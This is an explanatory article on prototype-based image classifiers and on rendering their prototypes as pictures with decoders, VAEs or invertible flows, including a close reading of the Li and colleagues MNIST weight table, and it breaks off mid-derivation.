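# Prototype classifiers whose prototypes can be rendered as images: autoencoders, variational autoencoders and invertible flows

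## How a prototype becomes a picture

A prototype classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns an input to a class by comparing it with a small set of learned reference cases, called prototypes. This is a form of case-based reasoning, which means handling a new problem by recalling a similar old one. For example, a prototype classifier for handwritten digits labels an image "3" because the image is close to a prototype for threes. If a digit could be a 4 or a 9, the nearest prototypes should come from both classes, so a user can see why the label is uncertain.

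Most neural networks for images pass pixel values through many layers of arithmetic and return a probability for each class, so anyone who wants a reason has to fit an explanation afterwards. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, objected that such methods can yield several convincing but contradictory explanations of one decision, none of them the real reason. They built the comparison with prototypes into the network, so that the explanation would use quantities the network computes anyway. Many designs have followed, and Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, treat prototype models as one of five families of self-interpretable networks.

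### From pixels to a class score

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly because shifting a handwritten 3 a few pixels to the left changes a large share of its pixel values without making it a different digit. A prototype classifier therefore begins with an encoder, a network $f$ that maps an image $x$ to a list of numbers $z = f(x)$, called the image's code. The space of all codes is the latent space. In the digit model of Li and colleagues, the encoder turns the 784 pixel values of a small grey image into a code of 40 numbers. The encoder is trained along with the rest of the model, so distances between codes come to reflect the differences that distinguish the classes.

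A prototype $p_j$ is a point in this same latent space. In the digit model it is also a list of 40 numbers, and training moves it about as it does any other parameter. To classify an image, the model computes the squared distance $\delta_j = \|z - p_j\|^2$ from the image's code to each prototype. Many designs then convert distance into similarity with a formula from ProtoPNet, the bird and car classifier that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced:

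$$\mathrm{sim}(z, p_j) = \log \frac{1 + \delta_j}{\epsilon + \delta_j}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that keeps the value finite. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, an image whose code falls exactly on the prototype gets a similarity of about 9.2. The similarity drops to 0.69 at a squared distance of 1 and to 0.11 at 9, so only images with codes close to the prototype get a high similarity.

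The last step is a weighted sum. Each class $k$ has a weight $W_{kj}$ for each prototype, and its score is

$$v_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\,\mathrm{sim}(z, p_j).$$

The softmax function, $e^{v_k} / \sum_{k'} e^{v_{k'}}$, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Li and colleagues don't convert distances to similarities but multiply the squared distances by the weights directly. A prototype therefore supports a class through a strongly negative weight, which lowers the class's score as the distance to the prototype grows. If every class has exactly one prototype, with a weight of −1 to its own class and 0 to the others, the model predicts the class of the nearest prototype.

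A person can check the classifier's arithmetic for any input by listing the prototypes, their similarities to the input and the points each one added to each class. But an entry such as "prototype 7 added 3.9 points to the score for class 3" is hard to interpret when prototype 7 is a row of 40 numbers. The encoder maps images to codes, so showing a prototype as a picture requires another map, from latent space to images.

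### Three ways back to an image

ProtoPNet gets by without building such a map. Chen and colleagues interrupt training from time to time, encode the training images of a prototype's class, find the code nearest to the prototype, and overwrite the prototype with that code. This step is projection. ProtoPNet's prototypes stand for parts of an image, so the search covers patches. The encoder turns a bird photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors, and each vector in the grid is a candidate:

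$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \|z - p_j\|$$

where $Z_j$ holds every latent patch from every training image of the class to which $p_j$ belongs. After the update the prototype is the code of a known piece of a known photograph, and the user sees that piece. To find its borders, Chen and colleagues run the photograph through the network, enlarge the grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, and cut out the smallest rectangle that encloses the pixels with the top five per cent of values. They then readjust the final weights. An explanation from the finished model pairs a test image with such crops: one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 for similarity to a prototypical head of its own species and 1.447 for similarity to the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The procedure guarantees a real image for every prototype, at the price that a prototype can only sit where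 some training image already sits.

The second way is to train a decoder, a network $g$ that maps codes back to images and approximately undoes the encoder. Any point in latent space then has a picture, $g(p_j)$, which need not match any training image. This is the original form of the rendered prototype, used by Li and colleagues. Chen and colleagues gave it up, writing in 2018 that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes on natural photographs. They were judging one architecture, but the problem has persisted. In *ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022), the decoded prototypes for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, were still visibly blurred, though the classifier was more accurate than a version of ProtoPNet built on the same encoder.

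An invertible encoder $f$ needs no separate decoder. Normalizing flows are networks whose steps each have an exact inverse, so the picture of a prototype $p_j$ is exactly $f^{-1}(p_j)$. Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024) built a prototype classifier on a normalizing flow in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*. They object that decoders give only approximate reconstructions, whose quality can suffer when the prototypes shift in latent space. They also object to projection, because an encoder can map quite different images to the same code. The one training image displayed may then share little with the others that the classifier treats alike.

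### Autoencoders

An encoder and a decoder trained together form an autoencoder. The code usually has far fewer numbers than the image has pixels, so the pair cannot simply copy the input across, and the encoder has to keep whatever the decoder most needs to rebuild it. Training minimises the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between each of the $n$ training images and its rebuilt version:

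$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \| g(f(x_i)) - x_i \|^2$$

In a prototype classifier, the loss combines reconstruction error with the usual classification error, and training lowers both at once. The encoder must therefore produce codes that separate the classes and keep enough detail for the decoder to reconstruct the image.

Squared error also causes part of the blur. If several images could plausibly have produced the same code, the output with the lowest expected squared error is their pixel-by-pixel mean. The mean of many threes still looks like a soft three because the strokes overlap, but the mean of many dogs in different poses looks like a brown smudge. Gautam and colleagues interpret the blur in their prototypes favourably, as a sign that each one represents the true average of some part of its class. That is a reasonable explanation of the blur, but it does not help a viewer work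 out what a blurry prototype depicts.

The error $R$ has a second weakness, which matters more for prototypes than for ordinary reconstruction. It only measures what the decoder does with codes of training images, whereas a prototype is a free parameter and need not be the code of any image. If a prototype moves into a region of latent space with no training codes, the decoder will still return a picture, but no training example has constrained that picture, and encoding it need not give back the prototype. Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pulls each prototype towards at least one training code. They reasoned that a continuous decoder maps two very close codes to similar images, so a prototype near a training code should decode to something like a real image.

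### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, attacks the empty regions directly, by training the decoder on whole neighbourhoods of latent space instead of isolated points. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, give the standard account. The encoder no longer returns a single code. For each image it returns a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for every latent dimension $i$, and the model draws the code at random from the Gaussian distribution that these numbers define:

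$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Writing the draw in this way keeps the randomness in $\varepsilon$, outside the network, so that training can still work out how a small change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would affect the loss. The decoder has to rebuild the image from wherever the draw lands. Codes close to one another must therefore decode to similar images.

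Left alone, the encoder would shrink every $\sigma_i$ towards zero, since noise only makes reconstruction harder, and the model would fall back into an ordinary autoencoder. The VAE loss prevents this with a second term:

$$L = \|x - g(z)\|^2 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2)) \,\|\, \text{prior}\big)$$

The prior is a distribution, chosen in advance, that the codes should follow. In a standard VAE it is a Gaussian with zero mean and unit variance. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over draws from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of its density to that of the second. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Minimising the combined loss also has a statistical justification, because under a Gaussian model of pixel noise the loss equals, up to constants, the negative of a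 lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the image.

For a classifier, a single prior at zero is awkward, because it draws the codes of all classes to the same place. Gautam and colleagues centre the prior on a prototype instead. Write $\phi$ for a prototype of the image's own class, and $d$ for the number of latent dimensions. The divergence then has a closed form:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2)) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(\phi, I)\big) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[(\mu_i - \phi_i)^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_i^2\right]$$

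The formula follows from writing out the two log-densities. For draws from the first Gaussian, the average squared deviation from $\mu_i$ is $\sigma_i^2$, the average squared deviation from $\phi_i$ is $\sigma_i^2 + (\mu_i - \phi_i)^2$, and the remaining constants cancel. The first part of each summand is the squared distance between the image's mean code and the prototype. The rest depends only on $\sigma_i$ and is zero when $\sigma_i = 1$. In one dimension, a mean two units from the prototype gives a penalty of 2, and a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 1.8 even if the mean equals the prototype. Training therefore gathers the codes of a class's images around the prototype. Because the decoder is trained on many codes from that region, the decoded prototype is much less likely to be an arbitrary image.

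A single Gaussian fits a class poorly when the class has more than one typical form, such as sevens with and without a crossbar. A Gaussian mixture is a weighted sum of several Gaussians, $\sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma_k)$, with nonnegative weights $\pi_k$ that sum to one. One samples from it by picking component $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then drawing from that Gaussian.

When each component serves as a prototype, the prototype is a distribution, and one can decode many samples from it. Carmichael and colleagues argue that this gives a viewer more information, because someone shown one picture of a blue jay cannot tell whether the prototype stands for the blue, the outline or the texture of the feathers. A set of samples at least shows what varies and what stays fixed.

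### Faithful and plausible pictures

A picture of a prototype is faithful if it correctly shows what the prototype contributes to the classifier's decisions. It is plausible if it looks to a person like a realistic and sensible example, whatever the classifier does with it.

Suppose a digit classifier has two prototypes that both decode to a clear 3. The first has a weight of 1 to the class "3", and the second has a weight of 0.02 to that class and zero to all the others. With the similarity formula above, an image whose code lands exactly on the first prototype gains 9.2 points for "3", while one that lands exactly on the second gains 0.18. A viewer who sees the two pictures side by side would take them for equal evidence. Both pictures are plausible, but the second is not faithful, because it looks like a reason for "3" even though its prototype will hardly ever change a decision. Conversely,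 an unrecognizable grey smear may be an accurate picture of a prototype that determines the classification of thousands of images.

A prototype can have one of the two properties without the other because different parts of the model produce the picture and the vote. The class weights $W$ appear in neither the reconstruction error nor the KL divergence. The classifier doesn't use the picture, so deleting the decoder after training leaves every prediction unchanged. The reconstruction error rewards resemblance to training images, so a well-trained decoder tends to produce plausible images, perhaps even for a prototype in a strange position.

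Li and colleagues raised a similar objection to activation maximization, an older technique that searches for the input to which a network responds most strongly. The raw results look like grey noise, so researchers add constraints that favour natural-looking images, and the final image reflects both the network and those constraints. A decoder also imposes such constraints, because it has learned how images usually look. The objection has less force here because the decoder learns from the same codes that the classifier uses. If a prototype lies among the codes of real threes, a decoded picture of a three accurately reflects the codes around it. This defence depends on where the prototype lies, and it doesn't address the classifier's weights. An exact inverse would remove the dependence on location, because $f^{-1}(p_j)$ is by definition the image that encodes to $p_j$, but it would still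 not show how much $p_j$ counts in the decision, or for which class.

Gautam and colleagues define transparency and trustworthiness separately. They call a model transparent if its prediction uses concepts that can be displayed as images, while trustworthiness includes the requirement that explanations represent the real contribution of the input features. They also concede that their decoded prototypes can be no better than the decoder. A sharp picture shows that the decoder works, but not that the classifier treats inputs near the prototype as a viewer would expect from the picture. That depends on the weights and the latent space, and has to be measured separately for each model.

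## The autoencoder prototype classifier of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues posted their classifier in 2017 and presented it at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2018. The classifier is small, and they printed the digit model's whole weight matrix and the distances for one test image, so a reader can redo the network's arithmetic by hand and compare it with the pictures.

### The network

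The main experiment uses MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Li and colleagues trained on 55,000 of them and tested on another 10,000. The encoder is convolutional, meaning that each layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. It has four layers of 3-by-3 filters that move two positions at a time, so the height and width shrink from 28 to 14, 7, 4 and 2. The last layer has ten filters, and its 2 × 2 × 10 outputs are the 40 numbers of the code. The decoder goes through the same sizes in reverse, with its own filters.

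Every layer ends in the sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. All codes therefore lie inside a 40-dimensional cube with side length 1, and the 15 prototypes start as random points in that cube.

The code goes both to the decoder and to the prototype layer, which computes the squared distances $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_{15}$. The matrix $W$ has a row for each of the ten digits and a column for each prototype, and the class scores that enter the softmax are $v_k = \sum_j W_{kj}\,\delta_j$.

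A miniature version shows the steps. Let the code have two numbers, let the classes be "3", "8" and "1", and give each class one prototype: $p_1 = (0.2, 0.8)$, $p_2 = (0.8, 0.8)$ and $p_3 = (0.5, 0.1)$. Set $W$ to the negative identity matrix, with −1 between a prototype and its own class and 0 elsewhere. An image with code $z = (0.3, 0.7)$ then gives

$$\delta = (0.02,\ 0.26,\ 0.40), \qquad v = -\delta, \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(v) \approx (0.40,\ 0.32,\ 0.28).$$

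The classifier chooses "3", the class of the nearest prototype, but with a probability of only 40 per cent, because distances inside such a small cube are small. With weights of −20 instead of −1, the same distances give "3" a probability of 99.1 per cent. In their real models, Li and colleagues learn $W$ during training, and the weights in the digit model go as low as −25.66.

### The loss

Training lowers four quantities at once:

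$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2$$

$E$ is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. $R$ is the reconstruction error of the autoencoder. The other two terms were new:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_{i} \|p_j - f(x_i)\|^2, \qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \|f(x_i) - p_j\|^2$$

where $m$ is the number of prototypes and $n$ the number of training images. $R_1$ takes each prototype in turn and penalises its distance to the nearest encoded image. $R_2$ takes each encoded image and penalises its distance to the nearest prototype. In the digit model all three $\lambda$s are 0.05.

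Both terms are needed. $R_1$ would be zero if all 15 prototypes sat on the code of a single image. $R_2$ is the quantity that k-means clustering minimises, and for fixed codes it is lowest when every prototype is the mean of the codes closest to it. That mean can lie where no image has its code, such as in the middle of a ring of codes. So $R_2$ spreads the prototypes over the data, while $R_1$ pulls each one towards actual examples.

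Computing $R_1$ exactly would require encoding all 55,000 training images at every step, so Li and colleagues take the minimum over a random minibatch of 250 images instead. The nearest code in a minibatch is usually farther from the prototype than the nearest in the full training set, and it belongs to a different image at each step, so $R_1$ pulls each prototype towards a neighbourhood rather than a particular image. Li and colleagues also warp the images in each batch slightly with a random elastic distortion to reduce overfitting. They define a prototype as a point "very close or identical to an observation in the training set". $R_1$ encourages prototypes to meet this definition but doesn't guarantee it, as the projection step in ProtoPNet does.

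### Accuracy, and what happens without R1 and R2

The digit model classifies 99.22 per cent of the test images correctly. Li and colleagues compared it with two simpler networks. The first replaces the prototype layer with an ordinary layer of 15 outputs and scores 99.24 per cent, or two more images in 10,000 than the digit model. The second makes the same change, drops the decoder and replaces the sigmoid with another standard function, which leaves a plain convolutional network. It scores 99.23 per cent, or one more image in 10,000 than the digit model.

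For a second test, they used computer-rendered colour pictures of 3D car models, each seen from 11 angles between −75 and 75 degrees, and trained the network to identify the angle. With 11 prototypes, it classifies 93.5 per cent of the test pictures correctly, against 94.2 per cent for a network without the decoder and the prototype layer. The gap is a single picture out of 154, and a test set this small could easily fail to show a real loss of two or three points.

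The car data also show how the two new terms affect the decoded prototypes. With both terms, the prototypes look like cars at different angles. When Li and colleagues removed $R_1$, or both terms, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. When they removed only $R_2$, some prototypes were similar to each other and the set no longer represented the whole range of inputs. Li and colleagues show one row of pictures for each setting and don't measure realism or coverage, but the pictures agree with what the formulas predict.

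Li and colleagues conclude that $R_1$ makes the prototypes meaningful and that $R_2$ keeps the explanations faithful by forcing the network to use nearby prototypes for classification. The claim about $R_2$ is too strong, because $R_2$ only makes sure that a nearby prototype exists. The matrix $W$ determines how much each prototype counts, and $W$ does not appear in $R_2$.

### Reading the weight table

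The design does not tie prototypes to classes. Li and colleagues decoded the 15 digit prototypes and called the digit a person sees in each image its visual class. There are three 6s, three 2s, two 3s and one of every other digit. The weights also give each prototype an assigned class, the one whose score rises most as an input gets closer to the prototype. Because the weights here multiply distances, this is the class with the most negative weight.

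The two labels agree for 14 of the 15 prototypes, and the lowest weight is usually far below the next lowest. For example, the prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for class 0, and its next lowest weight is −1.77.

The sign of a single weight means nothing by itself. Only the differences between a prototype's weights for different classes affect the softmax, because adding the same number to all ten weights changes every score equally. The sizes of the weights also need careful reading. A prototype that is the only one in its visual class has a weight between −17.53 and −25.66 for that class, while the 3s, the 6s and two of the 2s have weights between −8.78 and −13.64 for theirs. A weight closer to zero may mean only that several prototypes contribute to the same class's score.

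The printed distances for a test image of a 6 show how the weights act together. The image is closest to the three 6 prototypes, at distances of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41, followed by the 0 prototype at 0.70. The other prototypes are between 0.88 and 1.69 away. Multiplying these distances by the weight table gives scores of 24.3 for class 6, 10.2 for class 0 and 8.5 for class 5, with lower scores for the other classes. These scores fit the 99.99 per cent probability that Li and colleagues report for class 6.

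The 0 prototype adds 19.2 points to class 6's lead over class 0, which is 14.2 points in total, because each unit of distance from that prototype lowers class 0's score by about 27.5 points more than class 6's. The three 6 prototypes subtract only 7.8 points, because the image is close to them. If it were 1.4 away from all three, with its other distances unchanged, they would subtract 38.8 points and class 6 would fall behind class 0. The image therefore counts as a 6 partly because it resembles the 6 prototypes, but the classifier works by elimination, as Li and colleagues explain. An image lies far from the prototypes of the wrong classes, and those distances lower the wrong classes' scores. Showing only the three nearest prototypes would leave out the 0 prototype, which contributed most to the margin.

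The exception among the 15 is the last prototype. Its picture looks like a 2, yet its most negative weight is for class 7. Here are the weights of all three prototypes that look like a 2:

| Class | Prototype 12 | Prototype 13 | Prototype 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.53 | 1.71 | −1.31 |
| 1 | −5.63 | 1.49 | −0.62 |
| 2 | −8.78 | −13.31 | −2.69 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.69 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 1.56 | −0.38 | 2.36 |
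| 5 | 3.08 | 4.55 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 1.72 | 2.76 |
| 7 | −0.36 | 1.59 | −4.82 |
| 8 | 1.69 | 3.18 | −4.14 |
| 9 | 3.49 | 2.19 | 4.95 |

Li and colleagues explain the weights of prototype 15 by saying that classes 7, 8 and 2 share it, so an image far from it is unlikely to be any of the three. They attribute the sharing to the prototype's shape, a 2 that would look like a 7 if its tail were hidden and like an 8 if its upper-left end were joined to its lower-right end.

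The first half of the explanation fits the numbers, since distance from prototype 15 does lower the scores of those three classes the most. The second half is harder to accept. Most 2s look something like a 7 when the tail is hidden, so the other two prototypes of a 2 should show the same pattern, but they don't. Their weights for 7 are −0.36 and 1.59, and for 8 they are 1.69 and 3.18. The strokes of this particular 2 may happen to come closer to a 7 and an 8, but that wouldn't explain prototype 12. Its weight of −5.63 for class 1 is stronger than any weight of prototype 15, though a 2 doesn't look much like a 1. Evidently, weights this large can occur without an obvious resemblance.

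The published weights of prototype 15 also fit a different reading. It might serve mainly as a reference point for telling 9s from 7s and 8s, while prototypes 12 and 13 contribute most to identifying 2s. Its extreme weights are −4.82 for 7 and 4.95 for 9, so each unit of distance from the prototype moves the comparison between those two classes by 9.8 points in favour of 9. For 8 against 9 the figure is 9.1. If this reading is right, it hardly matters that the picture looks like a 2.

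An image whose code falls exactly on prototype 15 has a distance of zero from it, so this prototype adds nothing to any score and the class depends only on the distances to the other 14. The classifier could well label such an image a 2, despite the prototype's weight of −4.82 for 7. Running the prototype's own 40 numbers through the classifier would take little computation and show which class it gets, but the published paper doesn't report this result.

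Li and colleagues found prototype 15's resemblance to 7 and 8 after they had seen its weights. A viewer who had only the picture would call it a 2. Its weights are fairly weak, so this mismatch between appearance and weights does little damage, but a mismatch can do more. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) later built on this design in *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* and found a prototype that looks like a 0 but counts for the other class. Chen and colleagues had already removed much of this mismatch in ProtoPNet by assigning every prototype a class in advance. In the first stage of training, they hold each prototype's weight at 1 for its own class and −0.5 for all others.

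### From good reconstructions to faithful pictures

Before showing the digit prototypes, Li and colleagues report that the autoencoder's average squared error over the training images is 4.22. They take this as assurance that the decoder can "faithfully map the prototype vectors to the pixel space".

The error is low. It is summed over 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, so it equals the error from turning about four pixels from black to white. If it were spread evenly, each pixel would be off by about 0.07. But the error covers only training images, and a prototype need not be the code of a training image.

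$R_1$ supplies the missing step. Suppose $x_i$ is the training image whose code lies nearest to the prototype $p_j$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|g(p_j) - x_i\| \;\le\; \|g(p_j) - g(f(x_i))\| + \|g(f(x_i)) - x_i\|.$$

The last term is the reconstruction error of $x_i$, which $R$ keeps low. The middle term compares the decoder's outputs for two nearby codes, and it shrinks as the codes approach each other because the decoder is continuous. If both terms are small, the picture of the prototype resembles a real training image. In the car experiment, the prototypes stopped looking like cars when Li and colleagues removed $R_1$ but kept the reconstruction term, which suggests that this resemblance depends heavily on $R_1$.

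How close a prototype must be to an encoded image to decode to a similar picture depends on how fast the decoder's output changes, and continuity puts no limit on that rate. If the output can change by up to 50 units per unit of distance in latent space, a prototype 0.1 away from the nearest image's code could decode to a picture 5 units from that image's reconstruction. By comparison, the typical reconstruction error is about 2 units, the square root of 4.22. The paper gives neither the final value of $R_1$ nor any measure of the decoder's sensitivity. The sharp digits in the published pictures suggest that the gap was small in practice, at least on MNIST.

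Suppose $R_1$ is exactly zero, so every prototype coincides with the code of a training image. The pictures are then ordinary reconstructions, but they can still mislead a viewer about the classifier, because the decoder may ignore part of the code that the classifier uses. Take a code of two numbers, $(a, b)$, and a decoder that draws the image from $a$ alone, because $b$ records some fine detail whose omission hardly raises $R$. The prototypes $(0.5, 0.1)$ and $(0.5, 0.9)$ produce the same picture, but the prototype layer uses both numbers, and the squared distance between the prototypes is 0.64. If an image's code equals one prototype, a weight of −20 on that distance lowers the score of the other prototype's class by 12.8.

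The round-trip error, $\|f(g(p_j)) - p_j\|$, would detect this case. It is the distance between a prototype and the code obtained by encoding its picture. Two prototypes with the same picture get the same code back, so in the example at least one of them must have a round-trip error of 0.4 or more. $R$ doesn't measure this because it compares images with their reconstructions, not prototypes with their re-encoded codes. Li and colleagues report no round-trip errors.

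Even a small round-trip error would give no information about class, because $R$, $R_1$ and $R_2$ all ignore the labels. The minimum in $R_1$ runs over images of every digit, so a prototype can satisfy it by being close to a 2 while the classification loss gives it a weight that favours 7. Prototype 15 may be an example. Reconstruction quality is therefore evidence that the pictures look like training data, and fairly good evidence when $R_1$ is used. It doesn't establish that each picture shows what its prototype contributes to a decision, which also requires the weights and some check on the round trip.

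In their conclusion, Li and colleagues say that the model lets a user partially trace the path of a classification, a more modest claim than the one in their passage about reconstruction. The stronger claim went largely untested in the following years, for this design and for others. In *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021) reviewed networks with built-in explanations, including this one and ProtoPNet. They found that researchers had tested experimentally whether the explanations were faithful to the model's decisions in only one case, Melis and Jaakkola's 2018 generalisation of this design. They grant that a built-in explanation seems more trustworthy than one fitted afterwards, but want systematic evaluations to show it.

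### Missing colour and texture

The cars in the training pictures have different colours, but the 11 decoded prototypes all have the same colour, a kind of average. Li and colleagues conclude that the network has learned that colour is not important for the angle. They draw a similar conclusion from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes. The architecture they used for digits reaches 89.95 per cent accuracy on it, within the range of 87.6 to 92.5 per cent that they quote for ordinary networks of similar size. Each class has at least one prototype, and the prototypes have lost stripes, collars and texture. Li and colleagues take this to show that a garment's outline is more useful to the classifier than its fine details.

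The inference could be right, but an average colour would appear whether or not the classifier uses colour. Every car in the data appears once at each of the 11 angles, so each angle class contains the same cars in the same colours. $R_2$ pulls each prototype towards the mean of the codes around it. If the codes contain no information about colour, the decoder's best output is an average colour. If they do contain it, a prototype near the middle of its class will have an intermediate colour value, the same for all 11 angles, and the decoder will still produce an average colour.

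The design of the data gives a separate reason to believe Li and colleagues' claim about the cars. The colours are the same at every angle, so colour carries no information about the class. But this shows only what a good classifier would do, and a trained network can still react to colour by accident.

Suppose colour has its own part of the code, and all prototypes share the same average value there. An unusually coloured car then has the same extra squared distance $c$ from every prototype. Write $a_j$ for the part of the distance that does not depend on colour. The score of class $k$ becomes

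$$v_k = \sum_j W_{kj}(a_j + c) = \sum_j W_{kj}\,a_j + c\sum_j W_{kj}.$$

If the weights of every class add up to the same total, the last term is equal for all classes and the softmax removes it. With $W$ set to the negative identity, every total is −1, so colour has no effect. Learned weights need not have equal totals. In the digit model, the totals range from −8.27 for class 0 to 0.16 for class 8. If all the digit prototypes lack a feature equally, and it adds 0.5 to every distance, it would shift the comparison between 8 and 0 by 4.2 points in favour of 8. The feature can therefore change the decision even though it is missing from every prototype's picture.

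The argument from the data does not hold for the clothes, because stripes and collars are not spread evenly over the classes. Fashion-MNIST has separate classes for shirts and T-shirts, and a collar is a good clue for telling them apart. The decoder may omit details that the classifier uses. Stripes fall in different places on different shirts, so a picture that minimises squared error replaces them with an even grey. The encoder could record that a garment has stripes but not where they are, which would let the classifier use the stripes even though the decoder could not draw them. The network may also lose the collars, and this may cause some of its errors on one test picture in ten. In that case, the missing details in the prototypes would reflect a weakness in the network rather than the removal of details that do not matter.

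One can separate these possibilities by changing a detail in the input images, such as repainting a car without altering its shape or blurring the stripes on a shirt, and checking whether the class scores change. If the scores stay the same over many images, the classifier ignores that detail and the plain prototype correctly omits it. Otherwise, the classifier uses something missing from the picture. Li and colleagues did not report such a test, so their pictures don't show whether the classifier responds to colour and texture.

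## A prototype that looks like a 0 and counts for the other class

The ambiguous 2 in the digit model of Li and colleagues had fairly weak weights. In 2025, García-Cuesta and colleagues found a clearer case. They extended the network to several prototype layers, trained versions of it on MNIST, and compared the decoded prototypes with their class weights. In one model with only four prototypes, a prototype that decodes to a clear 0 counts for the class that contains all the other digits.

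### A stack of prototype layers

The extended network has four prototype layers. A convolutional encoder turns the image into a code of 15 numbers, and the first layer computes the squared distances from this code to 20 prototypes. A second encoder compresses these distances into a code of ten numbers, which the second layer compares with its own prototypes. The third and fourth layers repeat this step. Only the fourth layer's distances reach the class weights, whereas the original design sends the first layer's distances straight to them. García-Cuesta and colleagues wanted later layers to represent larger or more abstract patterns, built from the patterns in earlier layers.

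The loss applies $R_1$ and $R_2$ in every layer and adds a penalty for failing to reconstruct the distances. That reconstruction matters because no decoder leads directly from the fourth layer to pixels. A decoder there can only turn a prototype into a list of estimated squared distances $r_1, r_2, \dots$ to the prototypes of the third layer. To get a third-layer code, one has to find the point $z$ that lies at those distances:

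$$\|z - p_j\|^2 = r_j \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Each condition describes a hypersphere around $p_j$, and $z$ should lie where all the hyperspheres meet. A satellite navigation receiver solves much the same problem when it works out its position from its distances to several satellites. Subtracting the condition for $p_1$ from each of the others cancels the term $\|z\|^2$ and leaves linear equations:

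$$2(p_1 - p_j)\cdot z = r_j - r_1 + \|p_1\|^2 - \|p_j\|^2.$$

Suppose three prototypes lie at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the decoder returns 0.5 for all three squared distances, the equations give $z = (0.5, 0.5)$, which fits exactly. If it returns 0.7 for the third, they give $(0.5, 0.4)$, whose squared distance from the origin is 0.41 instead of 0.5, so no point fits all three. The algorithm then searches numerically for the point with the smallest total squared mismatch. This must be the usual case in practice, because 15 prototypes in ten dimensions give 14 linear equations for ten unknowns, and a decoder's estimates will hardly ever satisfy them all.

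The procedure then repeats down to the first layer, where the image decoder produces the picture. A picture of a fourth-layer prototype therefore depends on three rounds of estimating distances and fitting points before decoding.

### A score for the weights

García-Cuesta and colleagues also introduce a number for how clearly the prototypes favour single classes, the normalized negative entropy (NNE). For each prototype $j$, they reverse the signs of its weights and apply the softmax over the $K$ classes:

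$$q_{jk} = \frac{e^{-W_{kj}}}{\sum_{k'} e^{-W_{k'j}}}, \qquad \mathrm{NNE} = 1 - \frac{1}{m \log K}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{K} -q_{jk}\log q_{jk}.$$

The inner sum is the entropy of prototype $j$'s shares. It is zero if one class has a share of 1 and $\log K$ if all classes have equal shares. NNE is therefore 1 when every prototype belongs entirely to one class and 0 when no prototype favours any class.

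The NNE depends heavily on the size of the weights. A model with one prototype per class and $W$ equal to the negative identity assigns its prototypes to classes as clearly as possible. With ten classes, however, its NNE is only 0.03, because a weight of −1 gives the prototype's own class a share of 23 per cent. Changing the weights from −1 to −20 raises the NNE to almost 1 without changing the predictions. A low NNE is therefore weak evidence that a model's prototypes are not clearly assigned to classes.

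The NNE would still be 1 if every prototype that looks like a 3 counted fully for class 8, so a high score doesn't show that the pictures match the weights. An anonymous reviewer made this objection in a report published with García-Cuesta and colleagues' article, and asked them to check each prototype against the classes of its nearest images.

### Blurred deep prototypes and sharp random ones

In the first experiment, the four-layer network classified 98.05 per cent of the MNIST test images correctly, about one point below the single-layer model of Li and colleagues. The first-layer prototypes decode to clear digits. The second-layer prototypes keep rough outlines, and those in the third and fourth layers are nearly indistinguishable shapes that differ slightly in brightness. The NNE of the final weights is 0.26.

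García-Cuesta and colleagues attribute the loss of form to shrinking codes, which force the network to merge simpler patterns. That can't be the whole explanation, because the codes of the second, third and fourth layers all have ten numbers, yet the pictures deteriorate sharply after the second. The decoding path may cause the deterioration instead, since each further layer adds another set of estimated distances. Decoding the fourth-layer codes of real test images along the same path would help distinguish the two explanations. If these images also came out as smears, we could learn little about the prototypes from their own smeared pictures.

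For the second experiment, they copied the fourth-layer prototypes into a network with a single prototype layer and froze them, training only the autoencoder and the class weights. The shallow network matched the deep one's accuracy, with an NNE of 0.18. To test whether the copied prototypes were responsible, they repeated the training with frozen random vectors. The accuracy was again comparable, though they had expected a worse result, and the random prototypes decoded to sharp digits.

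The algebra of the prototype layer suggests why random points are good enough for classification. Expanding the squared distances in a class score gives

$$v_k = \|z\|^2\sum_j W_{kj} \;-\; 2\,z\cdot\sum_j W_{kj}\,p_j \;+\; \sum_j W_{kj}\|p_j\|^2.$$

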